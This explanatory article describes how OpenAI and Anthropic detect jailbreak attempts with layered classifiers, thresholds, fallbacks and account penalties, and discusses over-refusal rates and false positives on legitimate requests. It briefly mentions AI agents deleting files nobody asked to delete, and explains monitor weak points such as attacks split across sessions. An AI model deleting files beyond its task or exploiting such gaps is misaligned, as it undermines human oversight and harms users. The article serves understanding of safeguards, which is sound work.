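# How AI chat services flag and penalise suspected jailbreak attempts

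## What is a jailbreak attempt, and what can a provider do about one?

A jailbreak attempt is a prompt, or series of prompts, written to make an AI model give help that its safeguards exist to prevent. Suppose a shop gives its chatbot a discount code and tells it to keep the code secret. A customer who asks the chatbot to act in a play whose hero reads the code aloud is attempting a very mild jailbreak, while one who simply asks for the code is not. Companies that run general chat products, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), face the same tactic with more at stake, since people can use it to seek help with malware or dangerous pathogens. These companies train their models to decline such requests, run separate systems that check messages and answers, and sometimes restrict the accounts that send the messages.

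OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that the company released in September, has a similar definition: "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". Both definitions depend on the prompt writer's intent. An automated system can infer that intent only from the prompt and whatever else the account has sent, so it can flag innocent prompts and miss real jailbreak attempts.

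Penalties for users who repeatedly break the rules date back to at least 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published that year, includes a jailbreak that told the model to answer everything twice, once normally and once in an "opposite mode". OpenAI used human reviewers and automated classifiers to detect prompts that broke its rules, and users who kept sending them could receive a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. It said that training the model against such prompts had not fully solved the problem.

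### Asking, evading and looking suspicious

A usage policy is the provider's published rules on what people may do with its service. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit weapons development and fraud, as well as real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. A student who asks ChatGPT for an essay to hand in as their own work is therefore requesting something prohibited, but the request isn't a jailbreak attempt because it involves no trick.

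Two other entries on the same list, "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", apply regardless of what the person hoped to get. Read literally, they prohibit a hobbyist from pasting in old jailbreak prompts to see whether they still work, however the model responds. OpenAI's help page about account warnings likewise lists attempts to bypass safety filters as a reason for a warning, so an attempt doesn't have to succeed to count.

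Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a little narrower. It bars people from *intentionally* bypassing guardrails, for instance by jailbreaking, unless Anthropic has authorised them beforehand. The company runs a bug bounty programme to test its defences. Both companies repeat the ban in the contract that every user accepts. OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar clause.

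Innocent text can also resemble a forbidden request or an attempt at evasion. Programmers routinely ask how to kill a child process, which means stopping a program that another program started, and a crude filter could easily mistake this for a question about killing a child. The filter would then raise a flag, which is a record, made by an automated system or a person, that a message, conversation or account may break the rules. A flag is not a finding of guilt, and a flag on a legitimate request or account, such as the programmer's, is called a false positive.

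In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter triggered the safeguards on Anthropic's newly released model by asking how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the different types of cancer are. A second case is less certain because only the user's side is public. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of cybersecurity staff says OpenAI closed their account over pasted résumés full of offensive-security terms, then rejected the appeal.

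Dual-use requests are hard to classify because their answers could serve legitimate or harmful work. For example, a small business owner might ask how to check whether the company's web server has a known security flaw, and an intruder would want the same answer. Providers partly address this through verified-access programmes, which loosen restrictions in a sensitive field for vetted professionals. A hospital's security engineer, for instance, could prove their identity and then get more help testing the hospital's own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

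Verified defenders can get far more help than ordinary users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is real. With the access that OpenAI gives to verified defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI still monitors these users and denies them the highest-risk kinds of help.

### One message from start to finish

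Take the business owner's question about the web server and follow it through.

Automated tools scan the text first. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, uploads and the model's replies among the content the company checks. Safety classifiers do much of this checking. They are automated systems, separate from the model's own judgement, that score inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of prohibited use.

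One measure of a detector is its recall, the share of truly violating cases that it catches: if 100 messages in a test really break the rules and the detector flags 90, its recall is 90%. Higher recall tends to come with more false positives. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, tried Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 66.2% and 99%. So the newer system stopped more of what it should, and it also turned away nearly 5% of harmless requests where the older one had turned away 1%. (The test counted the model's own refusals together with blocks, so it describes the whole defence and not one classifier.)

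If the input check flags a message, the provider can block it at that point. OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked?* gives apparent attempts to circumvent content policies as one reason for blocking a prompt. A gentler option is to steer the reply. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives along with the user's words.

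The next layer is refusal, where the model itself declines to help, as when a chatbot won't write a fake sick note. OpenAI measured this layer alone by running a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the production safeguards switched off. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts in the most severe biological category, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. In cybersecurity the figures were 91.5% and 59%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, and none of these rates describes ordinary traffic. Even so, Astra gave unsafe help on about one cybersecurity prompt in twelve, which is a fair argument for having other safeguards as well.

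As a backup, the provider also checks the answer. In higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers score patterns inside the model while it generates text. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the product stops showing new text while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the answer ends there. Otherwise the text resumes, and the business owner might notice only a pause.

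OpenAI also runs a fast classifier over every conversation to find biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics. It passes those to a slower model that compares the reply with a list of threats and can stop it. All of these stops are blocks, meaning that a separate safety system halts a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have said. If the business owner's answer breaks off because a classifier misread it, that is a block, even though the model was already helping. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt.

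A provider can also use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model than the one the user chose. This happened to the reporter who asked about cancer, when Claude switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and announced the change before replying. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the same arrangement with Opus 5 as the substitute, chosen because it has less knowledge of biology and so is less useful to a malicious user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some higher-risk requests to Opus 5 fall back to another model and others are blocked.

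OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because the safeguards also hinder harmless users, ChatGPT lets users choose whether to retry the prompt on a lower-capability model.

Some analysis happens later, over many conversations at once. To monitor possible cyber misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. This can expose conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. OpenAI also uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when such systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff may read it in context.

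The theory behind looking at accounts as well as messages is that serious misuse may take many steps. In biology, OpenAI worries less about one bad answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesises that somebody trying to cause serious harm would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. In cybersecurity, it worries that a user can assemble a harmful operation from steps that are each permissible. The business owner's single question would hardly stand out in this kind of analysis, but the same question about two hundred strangers' servers might.

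### Four levels of action

The smallest thing a provider can act on is a single message. For example, ChatGPT can withhold an answer about malicious code and still handle the user's next question as usual.

A measure can also last for the rest of a conversation. After a fallback from Fable 5, Anthropic leaves the model picker on Opus until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request is still part of the conversation and can set off the same safeguards again.

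Account-level measures apply to later requests from the same account, even in a new chat about an unrelated matter. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a more sensitive filter that the company may apply temporarily to people who repeatedly break its rules, and remove after a period with few or no violations. In June 2026, OpenAI said on a web page that if a user had made many recent risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, extra checks could temporarily run on every request from the account, whatever the topic, and that activity in its coding tool Codex could affect ChatGPT. The July version of the page no longer mentions this, but that doesn't establish whether the practice stopped.

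The highest level at which a provider can act is the organisation, typically a business that has built its own product on the provider's model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

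Cutting off a company's access because one customer misbehaves can affect thousands of others. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request, so that it can block only the person responsible. OpenAI cannot currently reverse such a block. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* covers a related case, in which a member's own account is in good standing but an organisation they belong to is on hold because of unusual activity.

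### Restrictions with other causes

Plenty of interruptions have nothing to do with suspected misuse, and from the user's chair they can be hard to tell apart. Even the word "warning" is ambiguous. Anthropic warns people whose prompts seem to break its rules, but in 2025 Anthropic also used the word for the notice that a Claude subscriber had one message left before the usage limit. A usage limit rations how much a customer can send, and reaching it is no offence. (Getting round it is another matter. OpenAI's terms forbid that too.)

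A slow reply is just as ambiguous. An outage or heavy traffic can make the provider's servers fail or lag for many customers at once, while a safety check can delay a single reply. That delay can be long enough that OpenAI suggests developers show a loading spinner. Users are sometimes notified of a check, but OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says the notice alone does not mean the company has found a violation. Anthropic's usage policy includes the same caveat about blocks.

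Losing a whole account can also have an administrative cause. OpenAI may lock an account that someone else seems to have accessed, or disable one whose owner missed a deadline for proving their age or identity. It distinguishes both from safety suspensions. Anthropic bans accounts created from unsupported locations, and those users fill in the same appeal form as people banned for breaking the usage policy. The provider's notification is usually the best guide to which of these has happened.

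The newest source of confusion is that a chat can be interrupted because of what the AI did rather than what the user asked. When Astra works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, OpenAI monitors it for signs that it has strayed from its instructions, such as deleting files nobody asked it to delete. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the system may then pause or end the chat so that the user can review the agent's actions. Software developers receive the error code "misalignment_policy_violation", which is easy to mistake for an accusation against the customer.

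## How does a provider detect a suspicious message?

The simplest check a provider can run is a lookup. When someone uploads an image to Claude, Anthropic computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with databases of hashes from known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes this check alongside the company's classifiers. A lookup only detects catalogued material, and people can phrase a jailbreak attempt in any number of ways, so for text a provider needs a system that can assess new messages.

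Providers use safety classifiers, which usually give each message a score, and the system acts on any message that scores above a threshold the provider sets. Suppose a classifier gives the business owner's question about a web server 0.4 out of 1 and a request for working ransomware 0.95 (both numbers are invented). A threshold of 0.5 stops the ransomware request and lets the owner's question through, while a threshold of 0.3 stops both. A provider might still choose 0.3 because it would also catch a well-disguised attack that scored 0.35, and accept that some legitimate questions will be blocked.

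The older way to build a classifier is to label thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text according to a policy, then train a model on them. The classifier learns the policy only through these examples, so changing a rule requires new examples and another round of training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative that the company first developed for its own use. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, receives the written policy together with the text in question and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A provider can then change a rule by editing the policy.

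The reasoning approach takes more time and computing power, and it isn't always more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. Using a larger model doesn't seem to help much. OpenAI compared several models by their F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation test, the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard both scored 82.9%, although one is six times as large as the other, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 79.8%. On a second test, ToxicChat, GPT-5 scored slightly higher.

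### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI's current monitor combines fast classifiers with a slower reasoning model. Its predecessor, described in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), was a set of always-on biology monitors that blocked answers that looked unsafe and then set off an automated review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the newer design in more detail. It covers the flagship model Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three.

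OpenAI can pause an answer midway using classifiers that read the model's activations, the large set of internal numbers it computes to produce each piece of text. Activations form different patterns depending on what the model is writing about, and OpenAI trains the classifiers to recognise the patterns that tend to precede harmful content. Reading the activations takes little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. The patterns differ from one model to the next, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers again for each model. Sol and Terra have these classifiers, but Luna doesn't.

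All three models have the two-step scan of every conversation. The first step is a fast classifier that identifies only the topic. A nursing student who asks how influenza spreads between wards could well trigger it, but that only prompts a check by a slower model. OpenAI calls the slower model a safety reasoner and describes it as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoner blocks only replies that fall under the high-risk entries in its taxonomy of threats, which the student's answer should not. A virologist who wants help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus may still have the reply blocked, since OpenAI restricts some dual-use lab work to users in its verified-access programme.

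Splitting the work this way saves a great deal of computing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the slow model uses 100 times as much computing per message as the fast one, and the fast one passes on 2% of messages. For a million messages, running the slow model on everything would take 100 million units of computing, while the two-step system would take 3 million. The drawback is that the slow model doesn't check the messages the fast one misses. If the first step catches 95% of dangerous messages and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall. The risk of misses is presumably why Sol and Terra run two kinds of topic classifier side by side, one based on activations and one descended from earlier models. If either flags a message, the message goes on to the reasoner.

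OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-6 Astra in September, with one change to detection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the monitors now take in more context for users it has assessed as higher risk, as part of an effort to handle evidence spread across conversations. OpenAI also added a monitor for Astra, but it looks for misbehaviour by the AI and has little to do with jailbreaks. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came later that month, use the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

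In November, with GPT-6.2, OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company acknowledges that the limits obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At least some of the tightening was in the model's own refusals, which OpenAI adjusted "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A newer model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak, so a provider may have to compensate with other safeguards.

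OpenAI also uses classifiers against people who try to copy its models. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a second model on a frontier model's outputs without permission. The second model may have similar abilities but none of the safeguards. The most valuable outputs for this are the model's private reasoning, which users don't normally see in full. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract that reasoning. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. The difference can't be attributed to classifiers alone, because OpenAI also uses model training and technical restrictions on its developer interface to prevent distillation.

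Detection also depends on how much the monitor can access. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some business customers' prompts or the model's answers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that the existing safeguards check each of these customers' requests separately, which makes it harder to spot an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. In August OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. The content either stays on the customer's infrastructure or is stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a signal identifying the type of suspicious activity.

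### How much does the monitor catch?

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the two-step system on a set of cases that it ought to flag and published the recall.

| | Prompts | Generated answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, so they can't be averages. Presumably OpenAI counted a case as caught if either the prompt or the answer was flagged. If so, checking both roughly halves the share of missed cases in biology, from 10.3% when only answers are checked to 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the share falls only from 20.2% to 19.4%, a difference of fewer than one case in a hundred. The cybersecurity cases that get through seem to have harmless-looking prompts and answers, as one might expect in a field where attackers and defenders ask for much the same things.

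The table shows results from a test that OpenAI made hard on purpose, not the share of real jailbreak attempts that the company stops. The test included borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted to be sure the system would catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in real use. Clumsy attempts would probably be easier to catch than these, and attacks that nobody at OpenAI has thought of would probably be harder.

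More importantly, the card gives these recall figures without a false-positive rate. A detector that flags every message has a recall of 100%, so recall alone doesn't show whether a detector is good. In SecureBio's test, Astra allowed 95.3% of benign requests. This helps a little, but the test used biology questions and counted the model's own refusals. The false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, much of which has nothing to do with biology, could be far lower.

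In another respect, recall on single cases may understate the protection, because even a monitor that misses one case in five gets many chances to interrupt a long attack. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests without a redesign. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, where the attacker had to get past the safeguards across hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks. The attack's success rate was 10.0% in OpenAI's initial campaign against the safeguards, and 0% after further fixes. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak, and the UK's AI Security Institute found others in every round of its own testing.

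SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that isolates what the separate classifiers contribute. SecureBio tested versions of the model with OpenAI's biological classifiers on and off, including on a set of requests about evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused these requests. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. For a few weeks before release, the classifiers were therefore compensating for a gap in the model's training that a test of the finished product alone would not have revealed.

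### Anthropic's written rules

Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. Some are ordinary Claude models with special instructions, and others have had extra training for the job. The company can run several at once, each detecting a particular kind of harm. They check both the main model's input and its output. The input includes everything the model reads, so an attached file or a saved memory can also trigger a classifier.

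The best-known of these systems are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The constitution here is a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block, and is separate from the document of the same name that sets out the principles shaping Claude's character. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers had a language model write many example prompts and answers on both sides of each rule, then varied them by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on this synthetic text. One classifier checked the prompt, and another scored the answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. If a new threat emerged, Anthropic could add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real cases to accumulate.

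Sharma and colleagues also found that the system raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Both increases are manageable, but on a popular service the extra refusals would affect many people.

Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced both computing and refusals in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their classifier reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless out of context. Running it on everything would take too much computing, so a lightweight classifier screens all the traffic first and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. They also added very simple classifiers that read the model's activations. The resulting system used about a fortieth of the computing that the full-context classifier needed by itself, and refused 0.05% of production traffic.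 Anthropic and OpenAI now have rather similar designs, which run light checks on all traffic and more intensive checks on a small part of it, and also monitor the model's internals.

Rates this low depend on classifiers with a narrow scope. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that the classifiers on that model look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic doesn't intend them to block general scientific discussion or teaching material, but concedes that they sometimes flag legitimate requests, partly because innocent text can resemble an attempt to disguise something. Anthropic set a much wider scope for Fable 5, a far more capable model.

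### The safety margin

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic published after re-releasing the model.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences), writing exploits | Block it until there are better ways to limit access to known good actors |
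| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow it, though some false positives will occur |

Anthropic blocks many of the requests in the third row even though it doesn't consider them highly concerning. It calls this blocked region a safety margin. A classifier can't place every request exactly, so if Anthropic tried to block only dangerous requests, some of them would get through. It therefore sets the boundary to block some harmless requests too, and a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

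The business owner's question about a known flaw in the company's own server would probably fall in or near this third category. If Fable 5 blocked it, the owner would be right to call that a mistake, since the request was legitimate, but the classifier would be working as Anthropic had set it. Many false positives on Fable 5 are of this kind. Anthropic has decided to accept them, and better engineering would remove them only if it let Anthropic narrow the margin safely.

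The boundary also shifts as other AI models improve. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it considers help with finding and fixing a flaw beneficial if many of those models can find it. The company applies the same logic in a draft scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. In one of its examples, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been rated severe in December 2021, when the flaw became public. The same output would rate 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Recall, by contrast, counts every miss equally, however serious it is.

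Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. On August 7, 2026, it announced an update that, in its tests, reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic expected the difference to be most noticeable in everyday health and education, for example when people ask about symptoms or lab results.

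Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution over several weeks, describing permitted uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Some of those requests come from people doing valuable work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

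A provider can reduce false positives by raising the threshold for flagging a message, but this lets through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. It can also improve the classifier's ability to separate the two, which can be done without reducing safety. Anthropic says the update mostly did the latter, making the classifier better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. That is plausible given how crude the first version was. But an 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't show how the share of harmful requests the classifier catches (its recall) changed, and the word "generally" allows for exceptions.

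OpenAI has published figures on both safety and needless refusals for the refusals it trains into its models. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of safe responses to the most severe biology prompts rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while needless refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Most people would accept that trade-off for biological weapons, even though the newer model refused twice as many harmless questions in the test.

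### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if jailbreak attempts are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are real jailbreak attempts. Its detector catches 80.6% of the attempts, as OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor did on OpenAI's hard test set, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. All the figures except the 80.6% are assumptions, because the true ones aren't public.

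The detector catches about 81 of the 100 real attempts. There are also 999,900 harmless messages, and it flags 0.1% of them, or about 1,000. That makes roughly 1,081 flags in total, of which 81 are correct:

81 ÷ (81 + 1,000) ≈ 7%

So about 93% of the flagged messages are innocent, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless messages. Catching every real attempt would barely help, since only 100 of 1,100 flags, or about 9%, would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% would make about 14% of flags correct, and cutting it to 0.01% would make about 45% correct. A provider that wants reliable flags should therefore focus mainly on reducing false positives, because harmless messages far outnumber real attempts.

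Long tasks make false alarms more likely. Suppose the monitor checks an AI agent's work 200 times during an afternoon of programming, with the same 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 18%. Real checks on one job are not independent because they cover much the same material, so the true figure could be quite different. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its systems might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

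The harm from false flags depends on what a flag leads to. If a thousand harmless users wait a few seconds for a second check, or get an answer from a slightly weaker model, the harm is small compared with the benefit of stopping 81 real attempts. If each flag led straight to a ban, the service would ban about twelve innocent people for every guilty one (assuming one message per person).

A larger share of the detector's flags would be right if the provider used it on accounts it already had some reason to suspect. If one in a hundred messages from those accounts were a real attempt, instead of one in ten thousand, the same detector would raise about 8,060 correct flags and 990 false ones per million messages, so 89% of its flags would be right.

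## How do repeated flags lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban?

A single flag is weak evidence that a user is attempting a jailbreak. Several flags on the same account are stronger evidence, because people who fail to jailbreak a model often try again, while most people who set off a classifier by accident won't do it again that week.

Some misuse also can't be seen in any single message. OpenAI said of violence in April 2026 that a message can seem harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. For example, asking when an office closes is ordinary, but the question is more worrying from a user who has spent the past week writing about how much they hate somebody who works there. When OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tried the prompts with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning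 signs from separate conversations.

In cybersecurity, a user can spread the steps of a harmful operation "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", according to OpenAI's threat model for Astra. It also covers the case where somebody else has taken over a trusted user's account, and a sudden change in the account's requests might be the only clue.

Repetition can also be evidence of intent. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, scores each customer's pattern of use for signs of abuse, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Microsoft gives recurring jailbreak attempts as an example of conduct likely to raise the score. That makes sense, since a crime novelist may produce plenty of violent text without meaning any harm, but has less reason to keep trying to switch off the filter.

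### From a threshold to a review

The fullest public account of how flags lead to penalties is "Actor Level Enforcement", a short section of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. The section covers cybersecurity and biological or chemical risk. OpenAI repeated it almost word for word for Astra two months later.

OpenAI sets risk thresholds in its monitoring systems. When an account reaches one, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, have a person look at it. OpenAI uses various signals in the review to judge the account's overall potential for misuse, then chooses a measure or closes the review without a penalty.

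OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds for penalties. It says only that they vary between products and will change over time, so an outsider can't tell whether three flags in a month is a lot or how long a flag counts. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a published number would tell attackers how many attempts they could make before being penalised. OpenAI also keeps a longer internal report on Astra's safeguards and withholds details that attackers could use. But secrecy about the thresholds also prevents legitimate users with sensitive jobs from knowing how close they are to a penalty.

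Besides clearly malicious activity, OpenAI may act against dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". In cybersecurity, this can include repeated attempts to search for flaws on a large scale or to chain exploits, which means combining several flaws to get further into a system than any one of them would allow. In biology, it can include repeated attempts to get practical instructions that OpenAI's policy forbids.

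Legitimate users can also make "repeated attempts". A researcher whose legitimate question is refused will probably reword it and try again, perhaps several times, and in a list of flags this may look much like an attacker's persistence. Only the content and context of the requests can distinguish the two, which is presumably why OpenAI conducts a review after the threshold is reached and before it imposes a penalty.

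After the review, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, block a wider range of its requests, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or restrict the account's access to the model's most advanced biological or cybersecurity abilities. When its concern is greater, OpenAI suspends or bans the account.

OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can be defensive or harmful, and that its systems may flag some valuable defensive uses. It has therefore expanded its verified-access programmes, which should help professional defenders who know about them and qualify. A hobbyist learning security at home may still get flagged for the same exercises and find it harder to show that the work is legitimate.

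### The penalties, from mildest to most severe

Beyond blocking a message, the mildest measure OpenAI can take against a ChatGPT user is to end the conversation, for example over concerns about violence. It can also prevent the user from sharing a chat that contains problematic content. Neither step by itself closes the account.

OpenAI next sends a warning that activity on the account may conflict with its rules. The warning alone doesn't restrict the account. For some violations, OpenAI gives the user a chance to correct the problem, and may close the account permanently if the problem continues or the user doesn't resolve it within the time stated in the warning. A user who tries another jailbreak prompt after being warned about them is therefore in a worse position than a first offender.

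OpenAI distinguishes temporary suspensions from permanent closures. It sends suspended users instructions, but doesn't give a standard length for suspensions on its general help page.

Account closure is permanent unless OpenAI reverses it on review. OpenAI's examples of grounds for closure include child exploitation, facilitating violence, harassment and fraud. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean an account will be permanently closed.

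The furthest-reaching penalty is a ban that extends to a person's other accounts. When OpenAI decides that an offence merits a ban, it aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may disable the account involved, ban any other accounts it can link to the same user, and try to detect and stop new ones.

A user doesn't necessarily get a warning, then a suspension, then a ban. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence, so a first offence of this kind can lead straight to a ban. But OpenAI says it typically responds to problematic content from individuals with a warning or a blocked reply, and that it bans users for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances.

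The penalty for jailbreaking is less clear. An attempt can bring a warning, but OpenAI also lists "circumventing security controls" among the things that may lead to account closure. That phrase could include the model's safeguards, or it could refer only to things like logins and access restrictions. Even if it includes the safeguards, OpenAI could still respond to a clumsy first attempt with a warning and a long campaign with a ban.

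Anthropic publishes fewer steps. It issues warnings and may ban accounts for repeated violations, but it doesn't specify how many. Banned users of Claude's individual plans can still log in to export their data or delete their account, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on what they did.

### When one customer has thousands of users

A company can be flagged for messages its users write. Suppose a language-learning app with 50,000 students sends all their messages to OpenAI through an API, the interface that lets one company's software use another's. OpenAI may see only one customer, so if one student keeps asking the app's tutor how to make a toxin, every flag counts against the app.

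After OpenAI sends a warning email, the app's developer usually has seven days to stop the risky requests before the app loses access to GPT-5. The developer can use that time to find the student sending them, which is much easier if the app has been attaching a safety identifier to each request.

OpenAI suggests that developers create this code by hashing the user's email address or internal user number, so that the code doesn't reveal either one. When the toxin questions all arrive with the same code, OpenAI can link them without knowing the student's name and leave the other 49,999 students alone.

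When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may first hold back whole answers until they pass extra checks. If it has high confidence that the user broke the rules, it blocks the user's identifier, and all of that user's later requests to GPT-5 return an error.

OpenAI describes these individual blocks mainly in connection with risky or suspicious biology and chemistry activity. It cannot currently undo a block, which is severe for a decision that starts with an automated system, even if "high confidence" makes mistakes less likely. The student may not have an OpenAI account.

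The blocked student could get a new identifier by registering with the app again under another email address, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. An app that offers both written and spoken lessons may have to send the identifier separately through each of OpenAI's interfaces, because identifiers don't carry over between them. Even when an app uses identifiers, OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation if the app's users keep committing violations.

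OpenAI's rules for its specialised cybersecurity models are newer and, in one respect, more forgiving. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above certain thresholds can lead to a temporary loss of access. The whole organisation may lose access if the customer hasn't supplied user identifiers. If the customer has supplied them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

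In the GPT-5 process, loss of access usually comes seven days after the warning, whereas under the cybersecurity rules the restriction itself lasts seven days. A customer who needs a cybersecurity restriction lifted sooner can contact support. A developer who confused the two periods might wait for a deadline when the penalty had already begun.

OpenAI's cybersecurity rules also allow it to act on individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, and the resulting error can arrive in the middle of an answer. These customers still face the same kind of threshold for repeated activity, so they can lose a single reply, one user's access or the whole organisation's access.

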